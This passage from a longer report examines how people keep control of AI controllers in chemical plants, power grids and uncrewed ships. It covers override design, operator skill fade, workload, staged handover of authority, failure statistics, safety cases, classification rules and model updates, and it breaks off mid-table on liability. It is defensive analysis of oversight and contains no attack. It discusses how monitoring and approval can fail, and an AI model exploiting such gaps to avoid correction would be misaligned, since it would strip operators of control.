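
### Three ways to keep a person in charge

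During the first months of the butadiene project, ENEOS Materials' operators approved every valve setting before it took effect. A ship's officer using assisted steering instead watches the software act and steps in if something looks wrong. In the shore centres planned for uncrewed ships, staff would mostly wait for an alert that a ship needs help.

| | Approving each action | Watching, with power to intervene | Answering calls |
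|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check every proposal | From the first sign of trouble until harm | From the call until harm |
| Information | The reason for the proposal and a separate reading | A live view of the process and the AI's next moves | A summary for someone who hasn't been watching |
| Skill | Judging a proposal | Spotting a fault and controlling by hand | The same, at short notice |
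| Authority | To refuse, even if output falls | To step in before being certain | To take over and summon help |
| Override | Nothing happens without consent | Manual control that works if the AI fails | The same, over a data link |

Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use a measure called the last time to decide:

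last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes. If switching takes two minutes, the operator has 18 minutes to decide whether to do it. A gas-fired power station that needs an hour and a half to start, like the one Spanish operators called on before the Iberian blackout, can't help, because the operator would have had to start it 70 minutes ago.

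Approvals take time too. If an AI proposes a new speed for each of six compressors every five minutes, the operator receives 72 proposals an hour. Even an operator with no other work would have only 50 seconds for each one, and will probably start accepting them unread.

Even when an override works, operators may not know whether they are allowed to use it. The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI apparently weren't sure the decision was theirs. The call did no harm on a slow column, but in an emergency it could use up the time available to act.

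An override needs its own connection to the equipment, so that it works when the AI's server or network has failed. It must also transfer control without a sudden change to the equipment. If the AI has opened a valve to 62% and the manual control is still set to 30%, switching to manual would suddenly close the valve by about half. Control systems avoid this by making the manual setting follow the valve's actual position until the operator takes over.

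### Why the hardest cases go to people out of practice

An operator can have the time, the authority and a working override, and still be unable to take over well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators then handle only the hardest cases and no longer get practice from the easy ones.

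Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching a screen, an expert may control the process like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault or from their own last correction. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

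Knowledge also fades, because people recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The same could happen at ENEOS Materials as the people who once adjusted the two valves by hand retire.

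An operator also needs a current picture of the process, including what has just changed and what is likely to happen next. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without that picture.

Operators can't realistically supervise a system by watching a screen continuously. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.

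Checking the AI's decisions as it makes them is even harder. If a plant installed the AI because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't repeat the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Good control can also hide a fault. Suppose scale slowly builds up in the gas plant's cooler, and the AI keeps the gas at 120 °C by lowering the compressor's speed a little each day. The operator sees a normal temperature for weeks. When the speed reaches its lower limit of 70%, the temperature starts to rise, and the operator takes over a compressor that can't slow down any further. Bainbridge recommends that the automation monitor unusual movements as well as limits. Here, an alarm on the falling speed would have revealed the problem early.

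### What experiments have found

*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier studies for its argument, parts of which later researchers tested. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, software that applies stored rules. The system's role ranged from none to making the decisions itself. When it failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of that understanding.

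Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from working on a problem to watching it being solved. Their experiment was far too short to measure the effect of years without practice, so it supports Bainbridge's point about knowing the system's current state better than her point about fading skills.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation improved performance in routine conditions and tended to reduce workload. When the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These harms were most likely to occur once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

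In the gas plant, that boundary lies between the predictive model and advisory mode. An operator could therefore start to lose the ability to take over while still approving every change. But the meta-analysis summarised its effects by statistical significance, so a plant manager can't use it to estimate how much worse a takeover would be. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection that the predictions of models of this kind can fail in real operations also applies here.

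Computer help doesn't always improve performance, even when the computer is working. In one study that Bainbridge cites, performance fell because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Another found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. These studies suggest that automation helps most when a person would otherwise have too much to do.

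Recent work on large networks has described the problem more than measured it. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid operators, railways and an air traffic service, compared decisions in those industries at a joint workshop. They report that grid engineers have few decision-support tools, so the engineers look for solutions by hand and test them in simulation. This is slow, but it gives the engineers practice that they would lose if an AI supplied finished answers.

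Mussi and colleagues favour joint decisions, in which the AI can suggest alternatives or check a person's proposed solution. Checking the person's solution keeps them working on the problem, which the 1995 experiment suggests is valuable. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there are still few real examples of people and AI learning from each other. Their article is a perspective, so it includes no measured takeover times.

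### Trusting too much and overriding too often

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People also make the opposite mistake and override automation that is working properly. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In one study, people left decisions to the computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy and had the least time to check whether it was wrong.

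Whether it is worthwhile to have a person approve an AI's actions depends on how many wrong actions the person stops, how many good ones they reject, and what each mistake costs. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The operator rejects 15 of the 20, but also rejects 50 of the 980 good ones. If a wrong action costs $10,000 and a needless rejection costs $1,000, the operator saves $150,000 and loses $50,000, a net gain of $100,000. If a wrong action costs only $1,000, the operator saves $15,000 and still loses $50,000, a net loss of $35,000.

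A plant that records only the AI errors its operators caught will miss the times they rejected a sound action. It should also record what happened after each rejection, although it often can't know what the AI's action would have done.

### One operator, ten ships

The main saving from remote supervision comes from having one person look after several machines. Suppose ten ships each ask for help 0.2 times an hour, and each request takes 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours:

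share of time busy = 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

The operator is busy 40% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But if the requests come at random, about four in ten arrive while the operator is already helping another ship. When every request takes the same time, the average wait is:

average wait = busy share × time per request ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

| Requests per ship per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
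|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4 minutes |
| 0.4 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 0.6 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

The average wait of four minutes includes ships that get help at once. The others wait about ten minutes, enough time for two ships closing at 30 knots to come five nautical miles nearer to each other.

Requests at sea also tend to arrive together, because a storm or a patch of fog can affect all ten ships in the same hour. The operator's workload may then triple just when each request is most urgent. A centre staffed for an average day will be short of people in bad weather.

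The 12-minute estimate may also be too low. If the operator needs another 15 minutes to understand each ship's situation, a request takes 27 minutes. The operator is then busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is about two hours.

Krogness describes how the SEAMLESS research project plans to deal with this. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of them.

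If two operators look after 20 ships together, the proportion of requests that arrive when neither is free falls from 40% to about 23%. But if a storm triples the requests from all 20 ships, both operators are overloaded. The second crew should therefore be responsible for ships in a different sea area, and it needs time to understand a ship it hasn't been following. Krogness's account covers the design of the centre, so it doesn't establish how many ships a crew can handle.

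With two operators for the original ten ships, only about 7% of requests would have to wait. Staff costs would double, however, and each operator would be busy 20% of the time and spend much of the shift on the kind of monitoring that people do badly. Planners could give the operators other work, as long as the operators can drop it immediately.

### How many plants could run by hand

If an attack or software failure disables the central control system, a plant may have to do without automation for days. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the industry group OT Cyber Coalition published on 17 November 2026, calls for making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered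 attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

The figure comes from the 2026 survey of industrial security by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

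The large share of "don't know" answers may partly reflect who answered. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, describes them as IT and security professionals. A security analyst may not know what the operators can do manually. Still, an organisation that had rehearsed manual operation would probably have told its security staff.

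Senior executives were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every leader who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office computers. 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls, and 38% to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, warns that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not say how many leaders answered. Hinton also notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

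These answers are all opinions about what would happen, and the 15% does not measure how many plants could take back control from an AI. Losing the whole central control system is much worse than losing an optimiser. If the gas plant switches off the AI that chooses its set points, its basic loops still hold the last ones, and operators can change those set points from the control room.

Running without central control for 48 hours also takes a lot of people. Suppose a plant has 60 valves, and each needs a one-minute adjustment every 15 minutes. That is 240 minutes of work every hour, or full-time work for four people. With 12-hour shifts, the plant needs eight trained people a day, before allowing for breaks, travel between valves or anything going wrong. An owner who has cut each shift to two people because of automation can't provide that many.

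Many sites also depend on a few experienced people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

Water companies appear better prepared. A SANS Institute survey of that sector found that 61% of facilities had confirmed by testing that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. The published result doesn't specify 48 hours, and a full tank gives water staff time that staff at a chemical plant may not have. In SANS Institute's general survey in 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. The difference between that figure and the 15% in 2026 does not show a trend, because a plan for reduced running may cover only a few hours.

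### Practice, displays and earlier warnings

Bainbridge's most direct remedy is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If the AI at Yokkaichi saves 40% of the steam it controls, an hour of manual control in each 12-hour shift would reduce the saving to about 37%. The operators would stay practised at adjusting the valves, but they would learn little about handling faults from an hour of normal operation.

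Operators use simulators to practise handling faults. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly takes an accurate one and frequent practice. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, for instance by simulating rare events that the instructor knows about but the trainees don't. A plant whose automation hardly ever fails may need to spend the most on training, because its operators get almost no practice with real faults.

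Drills also have to include the people who run the plant. Of the exercises that leaders described to SANS in 2026, 83% required office IT security staff, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would operate in manual mode.

The survey evidence for drills is encouraging but weak. Of the organisations that tested their plans every year and fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Respondents estimated these recovery times rather than measuring them, and organisations that run drills may be better prepared in other ways.

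*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, reports that organisations rated themselves as well prepared nearly 1.7 times as often if frontline technicians took part in their exercises. Another passage in the report gives a figure of seven times for a similar comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear. Only a third of the organisations tested or simulated the recovery of their industrial systems.

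Better displays can reduce the time an operator needs to catch up. For the gas plant's compressor, a useful screen would show the AI's target temperature, its planned speed for the next hour, the range it expects the temperature to stay in, and how close each setting is to its limit. If the temperature leaves the expected range, the operator can tell that the AI's prediction was wrong, even before an alarm sounds. The screen should also show which tasks belong to the AI and which to the operator.

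Such displays have drawbacks. Bainbridge points out that operators can follow a computer's detailed decisions only if it works by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if a faster method exists. Operators may also come to depend on a display that fails along with the AI. One suggestion from the 1970s was to wire the most important readings directly to their own instruments and leave the detail to software. That arrangement would still help a plant whose servers have failed.

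An early request for takeover gives the operator more time, but its value depends on how fast the process changes. The compressor normally runs at 120 °C and trips at 150 °C. Suppose an operator needs 15 minutes to understand its condition and the remedy takes two minutes to work. If scale is raising the temperature by 3 °C an hour, it rises by less than 1 °C in those 17 minutes, which leaves plenty of time before the trip. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, it rises by 34 °C, so the warning would have to come at 116 °C, below the normal running temperature.

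Earlier warnings are also more often unnecessary. If they double the number of requests for help from the ten ships, the operator is busy 80% of the time and the average wait rises from four minutes to 24. The earlier warnings would then help only if they came more than 20 minutes sooner.

### When approval only adds delay

Supporters of automation reply that people fail too, as several of the accidents described earlier show. The tanker Apache's officers wrongly expected a trawler to turn, and Buncefield's staff used their alarms to control the filling. An AI doesn't have to be perfect to do better than a tired operator. A fair comparison looks at how the whole system performs with and without a person, including the faults that the person would have caught.

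As with the gauge and its backup switch at Buncefield, a second check helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. If the AI relies on a gauge that reads 15 degrees high and the operator checks its command against the same gauge, both will be wrong, and the approval step will add delay without catching the error.

Some events happen too fast for even a good operator to help. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada tripped. An operator who needed 30 seconds to read and approve a proposal would have been too late. This supports automatic action, but a fixed rule may be enough. The expert panel's remedies for Iberia included switching reactors automatically. Engineers can test this in advance more easily than they can test a learned controller.

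People can still control fast decisions by setting the rules beforehand and reviewing the results. Mussi and colleagues report that railways are considering this for rescheduling trains after delays. In the most automated version, software detects a problem, chooses a new schedule and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust how it ranks trains or how long a delay it tolerates. Supervisors can therefore correct a pattern of bad decisions, but they can't correct an individual decision as the software makes it.

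Bainbridge is often cited in defence of human control, but also accepted that some failures happen too quickly for people to intervene. If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

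## Testing, and handing over authority in stages

If a process can fail too quickly for anyone to step in, its owner has to make sure the automatic response is reliable before depending on it. Slower processes need testing too, since operators won't catch every mistake. Most owners therefore give an AI authority gradually. The AI works first on past data, then in a simulator, then alongside the operators with no effect on the equipment. Next it gives advice, and after that it controls the equipment, at first within narrow limits.

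### From replay to wider limits

For an AI that chooses the speed of the gas plant's compressor, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Errors when readings are missing, commands outside the limits | How the compressor would have responded to a different speed | Commands break a limit on ordinary days |
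| Simulator | Responses to faults too dangerous to stage for real | Faults missing from the simulator | Simulated and real temperatures differ by more than the agreed error |
| Silent running | Late or frozen readings, disagreements with operators | Effects of the AI's own commands | Engineers can't explain a large disagreement |
| Advice | Effects of accepted proposals, operators' reasons for refusing others | What happens when nobody can refuse | Operators accept proposals unread, or often have good reasons to refuse |
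| Control within narrow limits | Whether the closed loop is stable | Behaviour outside those limits | Any broken limit or unexplained takeover |
| Control within wider limits | The full saving, effects on other controllers | Very rare failures | The same events, or a change to the compressor or the model |

In replay and silent running, the AI's commands never reach the compressor. Suppose the AI would have cut the speed to 88%, but the operator kept it at 92%. The records include only the temperature at 92%, so engineers can see that the two choices differed but not which was right. The AI's later proposals are also hard to judge, because they respond to conditions the operator created.

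Silent running is still worth the time because live data has faults that tidy records lack. Verdict describes how Hydro-Québec, a Canadian power company, runs AI alongside its older model and has people deal with large differences between them. The company will stop using the old model "when they get confident". Setting a criterion in advance would be safer, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to become confident in it. The gas plant could require engineers to explain every difference of more than 2% in speed, and continue silent running until it has covered a start-up, a failed sensor and a hot week.

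Using the AI as an adviser gives a plant its first evidence of what the AI's commands do, but only for the proposals that operators accept. Suppose they accept 900 of 1,000 proposals and none of the 900 causes trouble. If 20 of the 100 they refused would have overheated the compressor, a closed-loop AI, which acts without approval, would have carried out all 20. The plant should therefore study the refused proposals before it stops requiring the operator's approval.

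When the AI first takes control, its speed range might be only 90% to 94%, which limits both the saving and the harm from a wrong command. Engineers can then widen one limit at a time, which makes new problems easier to trace. This is harder when conditions interact. Speaking about the ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned for part of a voyage, Patrick Ryan of ABS is quoted by MarineLink as placing the difficulty in the interactions between the navigation system, the ship's design and the conditions, rather than in any single system. For example, allowing an empty bridge at night as well as by day would also change what the cameras can see and how quickly a sleeping officer could respond.

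A plant can return to an earlier stage only if it has kept enough staff for that stage. If it cuts each shift from two operators to one as soon as the AI takes control, it may have nobody free to review the AI's proposals when it needs to go back to advisory mode.

### How much a trial run proves

Even a long run without a failure is weak evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

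chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. This happens when λT is about 3, so the bound is about 3 ÷ T.

ENEOS Materials' first direct test lasted 840 hours. With no dangerous failure in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is 3 ÷ 840, or 0.0036 an hour, which is about 31 a year. The test alone can't rule out a controller that fails dangerously every 12 days on average. People who know the column would expect fewer failures, but they need other evidence to justify that.

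For a safety function that works continuously, the lowest integrity level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

| Running time without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 4 years | 3 in 4 years |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 1 in 11 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required time from 300,000 hours to about 474,000, or 54 years. Ten identical plants could collect 300,000 hours in under three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same software, unchanged, under similar conditions.

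The calculation also assumes that the test conditions represent normal use. ENEOS Materials' 840 hours were all in January and February, and even longer winter testing would not reveal a failure that occurs only in a heatwave.

### Evidence from outside the trial

A simulator can provide the rare events. Suppose the compressor's cooling water fails once in ten years. Engineers simulate 3,000 such failures, with different loads, weather and delays, and the AI handles all of them safely. By the same rule, the chance that it mishandles one is below 1 in 1,000, so this kind of accident should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The real plant would take 30,000 years to have 3,000 such failures. But if the simulator leaves out the scale in the cooler, all 3,000 runs contain the same error. The runs also provide no evidence about events that nobody thought to simulate.

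With an independent trip, the AI needs a shorter trouble-free record to show that it is safe enough. Suppose the plant will accept one accident in 1,000 years. Without a trip, showing that the AI meets this target would take 3,000 years of trouble-free running, which is impossible. If a trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the AI can cause up to one demand on it a year, and three years without a demand are enough to show that the AI stays within that limit. An owner can complete that test, which is the strongest practical argument for keeping the trip independent.

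Once the system is in service, monitoring checks whether the estimates were right. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying safety performance indicators to the specific claims they support and setting thresholds for alerts. For the compressor, one indicator could be how many times a month the safety filter has to change a command, because a rise would warn engineers long before an accident.

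A safety case combines all this evidence in a structured argument. Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation for DNV, shows how a claim such as "the system is safe" rests on smaller claims, each with its own facts, assumptions and reasoning. In the gas plant, the main claim might be that the AI doesn't make an overheating accident more likely. It could rest on these smaller claims:

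- The trip shares no sensor, power supply or software with the AI (wiring drawings and annual tests).
- The AI causes less than one demand on the trip a year (three years of records).
- The filter keeps the speed between 70% and 100% (tests at both ends of the range).
- The gas has its usual composition (an assumption that an analyser checks every hour).

If a contractor later connects the AI and the trip to the same temperature sensor, anyone who reads the safety case can see that the first claim is no longer true and that the accident estimate depends on that claim.

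A safety case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want approval. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review examined the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people. It found that the safety case had missed the main dangers and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim as well as check the evidence for it.

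### How classification societies assess AI

Classification societies inspect ships and set technical standards for them, and some now do similar work for AI in other industries. One of these, DNV, published its recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, in October 2023. According to Hafver, it sets requirements for the assessment process, which then produces requirements for the particular AI and the evidence about it. The practice therefore has no universal pass mark, such as a maximum number of wrong commands a year.

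An assessor looks at the whole system, including the people who use it, because the same model can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, which summarises the practice, explains that the effect of an AI component depends partly on how much authority it has over people and other components, and on how far it acts without supervision. According to DNV, giving an AI more authority may reduce the overall risk if it does a task faster or better than a person.

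The practice also divides a system into modules, so that each supplier can provide evidence for its own part. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), by DNV researchers, describes how assurance contracts set the limits that each part has to meet. Suppose a camera supplier promises to detect a 20-metre boat at 3 nautical miles in clear weather, and the navigation software relies on that distance. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the software has six minutes to act. If a new version of the camera software detects boats only at 2.5 nautical miles, the navigation software has five minutes. That breaks the contract, so engineers have to reassess the navigation software but not necessarily the engine controls. They still need to test the assembled ship, because parts that each meet their contracts can interact in ways the contracts don't cover.

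DNV also has class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. These are formal labels that record which standards a ship meets. DNV divides them by function, such as navigation or engineering, by where people control the ship, and by four categories from remote control to full autonomy. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes two risk-based assessments that developers go through, one of the concept and one of the system.

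The type of approval matters to a buyer. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports an approval for a vessel autonomy kit, which the kit's maker calls a world first under these DNV rules. An approval in principle is an early review of a design and doesn't permit a ship to sail. The Japanese society ClassNK went further with ARS, software that predicts how nearby ships will move and plans how to avoid them. According to the website JLA, ClassNK evaluated what was new about the software, assessed its risks, tested it in simulation and validated the result. This is good evidence about the software's core functions within a defined scope, at least in simulated traffic.

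The rules are also very new. ABS published its first dedicated requirements for uncrewed surface vessels on 2 December 2026, according to *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026).

### What a model update does to an approval

A conventional DNV certificate normally lasts three to five years. When DNV (2023) announced the practice, it warned that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate for an AI system. That is true only of an AI that keeps learning in service, although the equipment around a frozen model may still drift. DNV sells continuous assurance, so it benefits when the problem is seen as broad, but its recommendation to reassess a system as often as the system changes is sensible.

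The most concrete rules for updates predate most of this AI. IACS, the international association of classification societies, sets them out in IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), which applies to new ships contracted from July 2024. The rules sort shipboard systems by what could happen if they fail:

| Category | Effect of a failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | No danger | Diagnostics, maintenance support |
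| II | Danger could develop eventually | Alarms and monitoring for machinery, fuel treatment |
| III | Immediate danger | Control of propulsion and steering |

Classification societies don't normally verify category I systems, which would usually include a model that predicts engine failures. If the owner lets the same model control the engine, a failure of the model could cause immediate danger, so it would move to category III. It would then need tests that a surveyor witnesses, even if its code and accuracy hadn't changed.

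Before changing a category II or III system, the people responsible have to analyse the likely effects and decide which tests and approvals are needed. They test the change off the ship as far as practicable. After installing it, they check that it works as intended and run a regression test to find any damage to functions it should not have affected. They must also be able to restore the previous version and must record every change.

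Regression tests work less well for a learned controller because retraining can change a neural network's response to almost any input. With ordinary code, an engineer who edits one line can often tell which functions depend on it. The society generally checks change records at the annual survey, unless the change needs approval beforehand. If someone wrongly judges an update to be minor, it could control a ship's machinery for months before a surveyor sees the records. The rules exclude the navigation systems that ships must carry under the international safety convention SOLAS, so collision-avoidance software may need separate rules for updates.

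*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats retraining as a modification and calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a possible new risk appears. For the compressor, engineers could replay a year of data through the old and new versions, which is about 105,000 decisions at one every five minutes. If the two versions set speeds more than 2% apart in 400 of them, engineers can study those cases, then run the new version for a few weeks without letting it control the compressor. They can't assume that the old version's three trouble-free years apply to the new one, because the two may differ most in conditions that the year's data didn't contain.

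*AI Assurance* (2026), which is about business software, warns that a system can pass a test one day and fail it the next because the provider has updated the model without telling customers. A plant that uses a language-model agent from a cloud service should therefore insist on a fixed version and on notice before the provider replaces it.

Another approach is to assess the procedure that every update must follow. MarineLink's *ABS Approves Framework for Autonomous Navigation Lifecycle Management* (2025) reports that ABS gave approval in principle to such a framework from the Japanese MEGURI2040 programme. The framework's developers used a hazard analysis that covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. A sound procedure can make updates faster, but somebody still has to test each new version.

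### Which decisions to hand over first

A company can sort decisions by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is to decide. Stewart and colleagues sort the uses of AI in electricity networks mainly by consequence. Reversibility and time also matter because they determine whether a person can help.

| Decision | Worst likely result | Can staff undo it? | Time to decide | Who should decide |
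|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant: change compressor speed by 1% | Slightly less gas | Yes, in minutes | An hour | AI within limits |
| Plant: vent gas to the air | Fire or pollution | No | Minutes | Operator, with AI advice |
| Grid: bid a battery into the market | Lost revenue | Yes, at the next bid | Minutes | AI within limits |
| Grid: split a substation tomorrow | Customers lose power after a fault | Usually | Hours | Planner, with AI proposals |
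| Grid: disconnect customers as voltage collapses | Needless loss of supply | Only after a delay | A second or two | Fixed rules that engineers set in advance |
| Ship: slow down in open ocean to save fuel | Late arrival | Mostly | Hours | AI within limits |
| Ship: turn to avoid a ship in a busy strait | Collision | Often not | Minutes | Officer, who may let the AI steer |

If a mistake could be severe and irreversible, a person should make the decision if there is time. If there isn't, engineers have to make it beforehand and build it into equipment that they can test. An AI might eventually do better than fixed rules at disconnecting customers, but it would need far stronger evidence behind it than a battery's bidding software does.

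The right row can also change with conditions. A 1% increase in compressor speed is trivial at 120 °C but could cause a trip at 149 °C. Small decisions can also add up, since ten cuts of 1% reduce the speed by almost 10%. The limits therefore need to cover the machine's state and the total change in an hour, as well as the size of each step.

### Who owns a decision

Each decision also needs a named owner. In the gas plant, the operations manager could be responsible for the choice of compressor speed and its results, while a control engineer maintains the model. To widen the limits, the manager would need evidence from the previous stage and the signature of a safety engineer who isn't responsible for production. Any operator on shift could narrow the limits or switch the AI off without asking. Taking authority away from the AI should be easier than giving it more, because a needless return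 to manual control usually does much less harm than an accident.

IACS assigns responsibility for a ship's computer systems in a similar way. The shipyard coordinates them during construction, and the owner takes over once the ship is in service, unless it appoints somebody else. The supplier still has to test its changes, but the owner can't assume that the supplier has considered their effect on the rest of the ship.

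Small utilities have less control over these arrangements. Stewart and colleagues observe that such utilities often buy finished tools, can't try out several options and lack the bargaining power to make suppliers adapt their products. At a minimum, the purchase contract should let the utility refuse an update and obtain the system's records.

### What the records must show

After an incident, investigators need to know what data the AI read, which version was running, what it proposed, whether a filter changed the command, and what the equipment did. They also need to know who approved or overrode the command and who last changed the limits. The clocks on the AI and the control system have to match, or investigators may not be able to tell whether a command came before or after an alarm.

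For a learned controller, these records take up little space. Fifty readings every five minutes come to about 5.3 million numbers a year, which fit easily on a phone. If engineers have also kept the exact model and its settings, they can usually feed in the old readings and reproduce the command. They can then change one reading at a time to see which ones affected it. A language-model agent's responses to the same input vary, so the plant has to save the original output as well as every document the agent read and every tool it used. Even then, the agent's written explanation may not describe what determined its output.

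Many utilities may lack the records needed to reconstruct an AI's decisions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI had used, what it had done and why. Because this is a single expert's judgement, it can't establish how many utilities have the problem. Wilden also reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

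Better evidence may come from New York, where the Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and to disclose their policies on it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with common governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

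The order began an inquiry and doesn't show that New York's utilities have lost track of their AI. It defines AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the examples in the coverage are mostly advisory, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation. The inventories will be much more useful if they also state whether each system can control equipment, within what limits, and who can stop it.

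### How many firms let AI act

Official figures are a better guide to how many firms use AI than to how many let it control equipment. Russia's energy ministry found that the share of the country's energy organisations using AI rose from 29% to 58% in five years, according to Российская газета's *Компании ТЭК переходят к стадии промышленного внедрения ИИ-агентов* (2026). The 58% covers any use of AI, not just closed-loop control, for which there is still no reliable estimate. The newspaper reports that the industry has not moved to fully autonomous sites.

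Poor data is one of the main obstacles in that account. An analysis of 840 tenders and the experience of more than 150 organisations found that poor data kept many promising projects from expanding. Data consistency between systems scored an average of only 2.7 out of 5. Eduard Sheremetsev, Russia's deputy energy minister, said that departments of the same company may define the same term differently and use different units. People can often work around such differences, but an AI may act on a pressure reading given in the wrong unit.

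Reliability is another obstacle. OATI, which sells software to utilities, repeats the argument that 99% accuracy would be excellent in marketing but catastrophic for running a power system. A system with that accuracy that made one decision every five minutes would make about three wrong decisions a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of decision, since three poor battery bids are much less serious than three wrong switching actions.

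Suppliers also blame regulators. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, advocates of new grid technology complain that years of rejections have discouraged utilities from pursuing it. One of them, Kim Getgen, runs an organisation that connects utilities with technology companies, so she has an interest in faster approval. Regulators may have had good reasons to reject some projects, especially when customers would have paid for them.

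Anton Rubenchik, digital director of the Russian petrochemical company Sibur, told the newspaper that autonomy requires trust, which comes from watching a system behave predictably over a long period. He was less worried about autonomy than about building agents that don't improve a process. Russia's energy industry expects to have a shared site for testing neural networks by the end of 2027. The site could help smaller companies most, since few can afford their own simulator and test team.

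## Law and responsibility

A company can name someone as responsible for each decision an AI makes, but courts and regulators don't have to accept its choice. Much of the law they apply depends on finding a person or company that did something wrong. When software chose the action, several people or companies may be at fault, and each can blame another.

### One collision and its possible defendants

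Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship hits a fishing boat at night and injures two people. Two weeks earlier, the navigation supplier had installed a new image-recognition model from another developer that detected small boats later than the old one did. An operator ashore, supervising three ships, received an alert two minutes before the collision. The fishing boat had no lookout.

| Possible defendant | Argument against it | Likely defence |
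|---|---|---|
| Owner of the cargo ship | It sent out a ship that couldn't detect small boats in time | The system had a certificate and was within its approved conditions |
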